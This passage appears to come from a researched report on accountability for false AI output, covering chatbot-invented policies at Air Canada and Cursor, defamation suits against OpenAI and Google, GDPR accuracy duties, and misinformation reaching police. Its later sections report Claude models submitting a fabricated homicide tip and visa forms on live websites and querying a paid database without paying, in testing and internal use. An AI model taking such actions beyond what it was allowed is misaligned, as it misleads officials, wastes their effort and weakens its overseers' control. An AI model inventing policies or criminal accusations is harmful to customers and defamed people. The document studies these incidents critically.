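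Air Canada's best-known argument was that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is his, although people often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada's own argument was broader and stranger, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for anything its human staff told customers. Rivers held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

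The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the case leaves open whether suitable terms could protect a company.

Rivers awarded C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, but they seem to be C$20 too low. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 in the decision, and the reduced outbound ticket comes to C$464.23 with charges and tax, not C$474.23.

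### Probably not a hallucination

The case probably isn't an example of AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. An Air Canada spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have matched keywords in a question to prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

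Whether the chatbot's reply was scripted made no difference to Moffatt's claim, but it matters to everyone else who asked about bereavement fares. A language model might give one customer the wrong answer and the next the right one, but a scripted chatbot gives the same reply whenever a question triggers it. If the reply Moffatt received was scripted, other customers very probably received it too.

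### Cursor's login rule

In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched between computers. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that people who asked why received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot, calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The email did not make clear that Sam was a bot.

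A user posted the answer on Reddit and Hacker News. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He apologised, blamed an AI support bot and said the company was investigating a bug. According to eWeek, he later traced the logouts to a security update, and the company fixed the problem and began labelling AI-written replies.

It isn't clear how much damage the answer did. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" at the start of her article but later mentions only reports that users were cancelling, and eWeek writes that some users threatened to cancel. Nobody has published a count of cancellations. The number of people who got the false answer is also unknown, though a New York Times article quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says "several customers" did.

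Some customers may have left because of the logouts themselves, without ever hearing from Sam. In an undated thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in … multiple devices*, users complain about the logouts, and one who needs several devices for work is thinking of switching to another product.

The forum also suggests that the bot's rule was based on a real one. One reply in the thread, apparently from a member of staff, confirms that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time", but adds that the company wants to support people who own several. A reply in another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, warns that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one of the devices. Customers could own two computers and use them at different times. If these replies describe the rules in force that April, the bot turned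 a limit on simultaneous use into a limit on devices. The answer was still false, but staff checking it against what colleagues had told customers could easily have approved it.

The bot didn't cause the logouts, which were a minor availability problem, but its false answer may have done the most damage by hiding the bug. Customers who believe that a fault is a policy have no reason to keep reporting it, and their reports can include details that engineers need. One forum user, for example, worked out that a single login in certain versions of the program opened more than ten sessions and pushed out the earlier ones.

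### What each company did for other customers

Air Canada knew about the error by 8 February 2023. The decision doesn't record whether the airline then corrected the chatbot or looked for other customers who had received the same answer. Rivers ordered the airline only to pay Moffatt, the sole claimant.

Cursor did better, at least in public. Truell posted his correction on Reddit, where the complaint had spread, so many people who had read about the false rule could also read that it was false. But anyone who had received the false answer by email and didn't follow Reddit could have gone on believing it. Cursor presumably had the addresses it needed to email them a correction.

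Labelling the bot's replies was reasonable, but it only helps with future answers and may shift some of the risk to customers. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice when you know AI can be unreliable. If a court decided it wasn't, a customer who had seen the label would find it harder to prove negligent misrepresentation. That would be a poor outcome, because a company that has a bot answer questions about its rules invites people to believe the answers.

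The two errors also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. Air Canada's chatbot described a policy more generous than the real one, so the mistake emerged as soon as Moffatt asked for the money. If it had wrongly told Moffatt that the airline had no bereavement fares, Moffatt might have paid the full price and never complained. Cursor's answer was restrictive in this way, and programmers discovered the error by comparing notes online. A company that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss false answers that deny customers something they are entitled to.

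### Later rulings and guidance

In May 2026, a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, went further than the Canadian tribunal. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither held that title, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The law firm Härting notes that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

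The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW could sue without a customer who had lost money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims. Further violations could lead to detention for its managers, so the company has a strong reason to prevent its chatbot from repeating them. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Germany* (2026).

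A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI has no legal standing of its own and didn't treat the promise as the developer's. According to the CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, a claimant has to show fault and concrete damage.

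Rivers and the Hangzhou court agree that a chatbot isn't a legal person. Rivers concluded that the company is therefore responsible for what its chatbot tells people, while in Hangzhou the same point helped the developer, because no legal person had made the promise. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada sets its own fares and could have checked a statement about them, whereas the Chinese developer ran a general assistant that answered a question about somebody else's university. Moffatt also had to prove carelessness and a loss, so the two legal tests differ less than the outcomes do.

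*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, the principle that a business is bound by those it appears to have authorised to speak for it. This rule would be stricter for businesses, because a company could owe the discount even if it had tested its chatbot carefully, but much simpler for customers.

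Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds a business responsible for an AI agent just as it would for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover and possible compensation for customers. It advises businesses to have people check the agent's answers regularly and to fix problems quickly by changing prompts and workflows, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers. The guidance doesn't tell businesses to contact customers who have already received a wrong answer, a step that neither Air Canada nor Cursor is known to have taken.

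### An incident or a service error

There is a good case for treating an invented policy as an ordinary service error. Human staff misinform customers every day, and companies respond with refunds, apologies and training. A security team has no special knowledge of bereavement fares. If it had to investigate every time a bot got a rule wrong, it would have less time for intrusions, much as invented reports took time from curl's maintainers. Moffatt's loss was also small, and Air Canada could have settled the matter in November 2022 by paying the refund.

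This approach deals only with the customer who complained. Like the agent at Meta, a bot may have given the same wrong answer to other people, and a refund to one customer doesn't show how many. Logging the answer as an incident makes somebody responsible for finding out, which the company can usually do by searching its saved chats for the false statement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Air Canada had run such a search on the day it admitted the error and found 200 customers who had received the 90-day answer, 30 of whom had then paid full price and flown. If each of the 30 had lost as much as Moffatt, the airline would have owed them about C$19,500, even though only one person had complained. A short email to the other 170 would also have been worthwhile, because those who hadn't yet flown could still have applied in time.

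The search takes little enough effort that a company should probably run it whenever a bot has misstated a policy, then use the result to classify the error. If only one person received the false answer and lost nothing, a correction is enough. Several recipients, lost money, a missed deadline or a false answer that returns after the repair would each justify an incident record, a named person in charge and a message to everyone affected. After the repair, the company should also ask the bot the same question in several wordings, because a language model can answer one wording correctly and repeat the old error in response to another.

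Customer service or the legal department can keep the record, but the security team needs to be involved if the invented policy concerns security, as Cursor's support bot, Sam, said its policy did. Sam's rule was stricter than the real one and didn't weaken anybody's protection. But a bot that told customers to email their passwords to support, or told staff they could share one login, would endanger accounts as soon as someone obeyed it.

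## False statements about real people

Jake Moffatt discovered Air Canada's error because he was the customer who received it. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used the chatbot, and may hear of the accusation only when an employer or a neighbour asks about it. Like an invented policy, a false accusation doesn't normally endanger anybody's systems or data, so it isn't a security incident. The accused person can still sue for defamation, and in Europe can also use data protection law.

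Such lawsuits are still rare. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list by the law professor Eugene Volokh, includes at least nine in American courts.

### The parts of a defamation claim

Defamation means damaging someone's reputation by telling other people something false. American law varies by state, but four requirements matter most for AI output.

- **A statement of fact.** The words have to make a claim that evidence could prove or disprove. "He was convicted of assault" qualifies, while "he is unpleasant" is an opinion.
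- **Publication.** Somebody other than the person concerned has to receive the statement. One reader is enough, so a private chat can count.
- **Fault.** According to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, a private individual has to show negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term is misleading, because it doesn't require ill will. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
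- **Damage.** This can be a lost job or a lost reputation, and in some states emotional distress is enough. For certain kinds of accusation, Delaware doesn't require proof of a specific financial loss.

The fault requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot because courts developed it for human speakers and publishers. Volokh argues on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that the company's knowledge counts, not the AI's.

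American websites can usually rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion in which Volokh took part, argues that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. That seems right when the company's own system made up the accusation, since no one else wrote it.

The four cases below have reached different stages, and only in the first has a court ruled after examining the evidence on both sides.

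| Case | Output in dispute | What the court decided | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A false accusation of embezzlement, shown to one journalist | OpenAI is not liable | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | 22 alleged statements, mostly about crimes and sexual misconduct | The claim could succeed if Starbuck proves his allegations | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
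| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An alleged life sentence for murder, among other claims | Part of the claim can go ahead | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Claims that linked the publishers to scams | AI Overviews are Google's own statements | Temporary injunction; Google plans to appeal |

### The journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint posted online. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that, according to the summary, Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of defrauding a gun rights foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters had no part in that lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offence. He sued OpenAI a month later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his case as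 apparently the first of its kind.

The court refused to dismiss the case at the outset. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, says she did so on several independent grounds.

One ground for the ruling was that a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position" could not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Judge Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist, Riehl, that it could be inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl also admitted he hadn't believed the accusation.

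Another ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination can never have acted with actual malice. If Cason meant that, the ruling goes too far. A company can work to reduce errors in general and still know about a particular error, especially after somebody has complained about it.

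The facts were also unusually good for OpenAI, since the only known reader was a sceptical journalist summarising a document available on the web. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have no such document to check and may simply reject the applicant. Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise it carries a considerable risk of error. This seems the better view, because someone can lose a job over the statement "he may have embezzled money".

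### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Judge Meghan Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out a much longer history, but nearly all of it comes from Robby Starbuck's complaint. At this stage a Delaware judge has to assume the complaint is true, and Adams wrote that she did not mean to endorse it.

Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee. He alleges that in December 2023 Google's chatbot, Bard, falsely connected him with a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained publicly on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. The employee wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into Gemini, its newer AI product. Starbuck says the false statements continued, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12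 August 2025.

He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI products made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order, was involved in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and pleaded guilty after a shooting. Two mention an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

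The 22 statements at issue in Starbuck's lawsuit all date from more than a year after Bard became part of Gemini, so Bard's 2023 answers matter mainly as evidence of what Google knew. When Starbuck sued in October 2025, however, a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard.

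Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the statements, shown actual malice, or shown the kind of damage Tennessee law requires. It also argued that its warnings about accuracy would stop a reasonable person from relying on the answers. For this motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that question.

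On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments. In Delaware, a claim can proceed at this stage if it could possibly succeed, even if it probably won't. Starbuck says that two people approached him about accusations they had seen in Google's products, and he didn't have to name those people yet. Delaware also doesn't require him to show that readers believed the statements. Adams could not assess the warnings without knowing their wording or who had seen them. Starbuck's account of fearing an attack on his family was enough to meet the damage requirement at this stage.

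The weakest evidence is the chatbot's own output. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he can't reasonably rely on the AI's statements while calling it a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams allowed both admissions because they could be true, and said the parties could test them at the next stage, when they exchange evidence.

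The chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 and its explanation of its developers' intentions are probably two more confabulations. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of what other users have received, and the figure is as precise as the invented birthdays DeepSeek-V3 produced. A model's answer about why its developers designed it a certain way also doesn't show what they intended. Google's records would be much better evidence on both points.

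Summaries of the case can present allegations as findings. The OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, opens with an AI-generated summary that presents as fact the allegation that Google's AI made false statements. The explanation below the summary uses the word "allegedly".

### James Keene's life sentence

James Keene is an author and television producer whose work as an FBI informant inspired the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results. Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to go ahead in September 2026, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported.

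*Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports the allegations in the complaint that Keene filed in October. Keene alleges that in late May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He alleges that a later version said he was imprisoned for murdering three women. Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error" by its AI.

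Keene says that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, another AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence in North Carolina. Others that summer and autumn allegedly called him a drug and gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. His complaint names people who it says saw the same or similar results, which Starbuck's does not. (It asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another, without explaining the difference.)

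Google's defence is close to the one that succeeded in Walters. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), it told the court in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers are attached to them. It also called the summaries starting points for research. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, so he couldn't dismiss the case on that basis. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene will have to prove actual malice.

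### A German court calls AI Overviews Google's own words

Two Munich publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, had a similar complaint. When people searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* adds that the overview also listed subscription traps and poor customer service. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, but according to ASIS International (2026), Google did not correct the information.

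The Regional Court of Munich found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained. It issued a temporary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) explains that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had previously treated search engines and autocomplete as indirect infringers because they only helped people find content. The Munich court classified Google as a direct infringer because, in its view, an AI Overview makes "independent, new, and substantive statements" that only Google can check against their source pages.

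Google argued that users know AI answers are unreliable and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to do more research doesn't excuse a summary that makes sense on its own. It added that Google was in effect calling its own feature untrustworthy. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since none of the linked sites had accused them of anything.

This answers the disclaimer defence more strongly than either American judge has so far, because both left the question for later. But it is a preliminary decision by a regional court, as UTS (2026) notes, and the publishers are companies rather than individuals. Google has said it will appeal, calling the errors "specific and narrow". The court ordered Google to pay only 80 percent of the legal costs, which suggests that the publishers did not win on every point. Its reasoning matches that of the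 court in Hamm, which a month earlier treated a clinic chatbot's false claims about its doctors as the company's own conduct.

### Whether a complaint changes the company's liability

A complaint probably makes the most difference when an American public figure sues. Before anyone complains, the company can argue, as OpenAI did successfully, that nobody there knew about the statement. That defence is much weaker once the people responsible for it know the statement is false and leave it in circulation. Volokh wrote that continuing after a warning might be enough to show actual malice in Starbuck's case, if Starbuck can prove it happened. Adams noted that courts can infer actual malice from a refusal to retract.

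But a complaint alone isn't enough. The plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew, and a letter to the legal department may not have reached them. Adams was willing to assume for now that the letter had reached them, or that the lawyers were among those responsible.

Google could also have known about one false statement without knowing about the next. Starbuck's letters predate all 22 statements, but Adams had not seen them, so didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. If they listed the accusation of rape, Google had a specific warning before that accusation allegedly appeared again. If they mentioned only the claim about the white supremacist, it is harder to argue that Google knew its AI would invent a shooting two months later.

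Keene's case is clearer on this point. If his account is accurate, Google apologised for the false claim about a life sentence, and its AI repeated much the same claim a year later. The "kingpin" statement is a new accusation, so his 2025 complaints are weaker evidence about that. They are still some evidence, because a company that knows its product has falsely attributed several crimes to one person has good reason to check its other output about that person's criminal record.

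Private individuals only have to show carelessness, so a complaint helps but isn't essential. A company might be careless the first time its product accuses someone of murder, for example if it attributes the claim to a page without checking that the page supports it. The complaint seems to have mattered even less in Munich, because the court held Google responsible as the author rather than as an indirect infringer, who in Germany generally has to act only after someone points out the problem. A complaint also doesn't help if nobody else saw the false statements, so if Starbuck alone had seen the 22 statements, his claim would fail however many letters he had sent.

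In the United States, liability for a false statement doesn't depend entirely on what the company did after it was told of the error, but when the statement is about a well-known person, that may well matter most. A complaint works much like an incident report, since it records when the company learned of the error and gives somebody the chance to stop it. If it goes to a general feedback address that nobody reads, it may still be used later as evidence.

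Under a rule based on complaints, a convicted fraudster could claim that a true statement about his conviction is false, and a company worried about lawsuits might remove it without checking. The rule also gives a company little reason to look for false accusations itself, because it is safer not to know about them. Making the company liable from the start, as the Munich court did, removes this reason to avoid looking, but it could lead companies to stop their products from answering any questions about people.

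### What the company can do with a complaint

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule that required Starbuck to do so, but how to fix it is a fair engineering question. A language model generates a false sentence again each time, often in different words, so there may be no stored text to delete, as there would be on a newspaper's website.

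Blocking any answer about the person's criminal record would be quick, but it would also suppress true statements and could affect other people with the same name. For AI Overviews, the comparison that the Munich court described looks better. Before showing an accusation, the system would check that a linked page makes it. That should have caught the claim about Keene's life sentence, if Wikipedia didn't mention one. It would not help when the page itself is wrong, and a checking model would make some mistakes.

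The company then has to test the repair, and a few answers without the false claim prove little. If engineers ask about Keene 100 times and never see the claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If 10,000 people a month asked similar questions, up to about 300 a month could get a false accusation. The engineers should test again whenever the company changes the model. They should also save the original answer before making any repair, because Keene may need it as evidence.

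A person who complains about a false statement can help the company find it by sending the whole exchange and its date. Any document that disproves the claim is also useful, as are the names of other people who saw the answer.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires anyone who decides how and why to use personal data to keep it accurate. They must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, bearing in mind what the data is for. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, without having to prove actual malice or damage to their reputation. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and it must tell anyone who received the data about any correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

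Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that a teacher in Lyon has a conviction for theft, and she has none. Like the finance director's invented phone number, the false conviction is very likely personal data. The teacher can ask the company behind the chatbot to correct it. She doesn't have to show that the parent believed it, that anyone at the company knew about it or that she lost her job. If the company refuses, she can complain to her data protection authority without hiring a lawyer. (The Munich publishers could not have done this, because the GDPR protects people and not companies.)

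The parent asked a factual question about a real person, and a warning about errors doesn't make the answer accurate. The company might respond that it gives users that warning and that a chatbot's purpose is to generate plausible text, not to keep records about teachers. This argument isn't absurd, because the law judges accuracy in light of the purpose, but it fits a novelist who asks for a story about a thieving teacher better than a parent who wants facts.

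Whether a company has taken "every reasonable step" depends partly on whether it has received a complaint. A company can't check in advance every sentence its model might generate about every person in Europe. Once the teacher has pointed out a particular falsehood, stopping it is a much smaller task, and so more reasonable to expect.

It is less clear what the company should correct. If the model learned a false story about the teacher from a web page, it may have a fairly stable tendency to repeat it. One could then say that the model itself holds inaccurate data about her, so a filter would only hide the error, and complete correction might require changing the model. If the model instead made up the theft on the spot, it may contain nothing about her. The false answer would then be the only inaccurate data, and a filter that reliably prevents it would be enough. The answer breaks the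 accuracy rule in both cases, and the teacher can't tell which one happened, so it would be unfair to make her right depend on it.

### Why an inaccurate answer is usually not a data breach

The invented theft isn't a personal data breach, because a breach requires a failure of security and the teacher's real records are as safe as before.

The matter is no less serious in law. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its basic principles, including accuracy. The maximum fines for failing to secure data or report a breach are half that.

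The argument for calling an answer a breach is stronger when it mixes true and false details. Suppose the chatbot also correctly states which village the teacher lives in, how many children she has and that she took sick leave for depression. These details make the invented conviction more believable and leave no doubt about which teacher it concerns. They also give the parent private information. On this argument, it would be artificial to call the answer a mere inaccuracy because one sentence is false.

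The argument is right about the harm, but the classification depends on where each true detail came from. If the village appears on the school's public website, repeating it doesn't reveal anything confidential. If the sick leave came from a personnel file that the school's chatbot should not have been able to open for parents, the school has had an unauthorised disclosure, even if the chatbot had not invented the theft. Details the model learned from its training data are harder to classify. Using them may be unlawful, but it isn't necessarily a security failure.

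The school therefore has to check each detail in the answer. The likely mistake is to see that the conviction is false, call the whole answer a hallucination and close the case while the personnel file is still open to anyone who asks. It would be worse for the teacher if somebody confirmed that the details about her village and children are correct and concluded that the conviction must be real too.

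A false answer can also alter existing personal data. If the school's software saves the chatbot's summary over the correct entry in the teacher's file, the file then lists a conviction that never happened. If a missing access control allowed the software to overwrite the entry, there is a good case for calling that a personal data breach, even if nobody outside the school sees it.

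## False information given to the police

A police force that believes false information can send detectives after a witness or bar people from a football ground. In July 2026 an AI model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about a murder, but nobody acted on it. In October 2025 an English police force wrote a report on whether an Israeli club's supporters should attend a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match that Microsoft's assistant Copilot had invented, and officials relied on the report.

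### The tip to Philadelphia's police

The tip came from an automated test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

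One of the random pages, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The police department set up the site to gather information from the public. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The site gave no description of the killer. The tip also asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

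These oddities suggest that the model was imitating the usual wording of a tip. Since Anthropic had asked it to make up a task, the tip isn't quite a confabulation. The harm came from sending it to people who would read it as a witness's account.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It was a near miss because no detective read it. The accounts give no reason for the spam label. If the reason was the empty contact fields, the same tip with an invented name and phone number might have got through, and checking it would have taken up detectives' time, much as false breach reports take up a security team's.

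### Eighty-one days from the tip to the warning

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October, day 83. (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. TechCrunch reported a notification on the 7th and a meeting on the 8th, which probably explains the difference.)

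The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was nearly twelve weeks: Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to report it. Better monitoring would therefore have saved far more time than faster reporting.

Anthropic still needs to justify the nine-day delay. It says it shared the finding "as soon as our technical review was complete". A review may well have been necessary to explain the model's behaviour, but the police needed only the date, the web address and the wording to find the tip. Any detective working on it would have spent those nine days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic could have sent a short warning first and the explanation later.

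### Anthropic's explanation and changes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among several cases in which Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fortune quotes this explanation in its article about the tip, but it doesn't explain the tip well, because no restriction was blocking the model.

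Anthropic says of the tip that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its view may change. This explanation is plausible, and it puts much of the responsibility on the design of a test that let a model fill in forms on randomly chosen live websites.

An instruction not to submit forms probably wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. These appear to be the US visa applications described in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A model sent one in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic didn't tell it about them until 8 October, at least 130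 days after the first was sent.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is the strongest of its changes, since a model without a connection can't submit a form, whatever its instructions say. But it doesn't cover the cases that came from ordinary work inside the company. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, and it is changing how it trains its models, though it acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough.

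### Why disclose a tip that nobody acted on

One could reasonably argue for saying nothing about such a tip, because the police had already set it aside and saw no sign that their systems had been breached, and the news could distress the victim's family. Anthropic says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

The police did not know that an AI had written to them until Anthropic told them. The tip was anonymous, so Anthropic was probably the only organisation that could identify the sender. Once the police knew, they could label the entry correctly and look for others like it. The false tip alone is weak evidence of a wider problem, but together with 20 visa applications it shows that Anthropic's models repeatedly sent official forms they should not have. Other agencies with public forms can use that information to check their own records.

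Anthropic said it reported publicly because it is "important to be transparent" about what it sees its models do in testing and use. It told the agencies directly but left their names out of its public report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police disclosed their own involvement.

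On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that notifying those affected by such incidents was "not optional". The announcement set out no penalties, and it can't explain why Anthropic told the police, because the company had done so two days earlier. The task force described the activity as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" suggests an intention to deceive, and nothing published about the tip shows one. The police were more careful, complaining that an AI system had presented fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

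Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. The 72-day delay supports his point. Outsiders heard about this tip because Anthropic eventually found it, and they cannot know about any it has missed.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Before the match, the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on crowd safety, considered whether Maccabi's supporters could attend. West Midlands Police assessed the risk and recommended against it.

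Two official documents describe what followed. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) is a report by the Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) is a letter containing preliminary findings by Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A police commander sends the advisory group a letter with false claims about Maccabi's supporters |
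| 16 October | The group decides that no away supporters should attend |
| 24 October | The group meets again and considers a written police report that mentions the invented match |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi Tel Aviv without away supporters |
| 1 December | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs the invented match came from "social media scraping" |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs it came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI |
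| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs that it came from Copilot |

According to the report of 24 October, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs did not play each other that day. One person in the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination".

The invented match can't have caused the group's decision on the ban, because it appeared in a document that the group considered eight days later. It could still have helped to keep the ban in place, because the group's chair intended to rely on the document for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". News coverage nonetheless often presents the match as part of the reason for the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*, for example, calls it a claim "used to help justify" the ban.

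Copilot's other errors may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. Some of the information in the letter of 10 October, which preceded the ban, came from an AI search, but it isn't clear exactly which claims came from Copilot. The letter stated that people "were thrown into the river", and the later report blamed Maccabi's supporters for this. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

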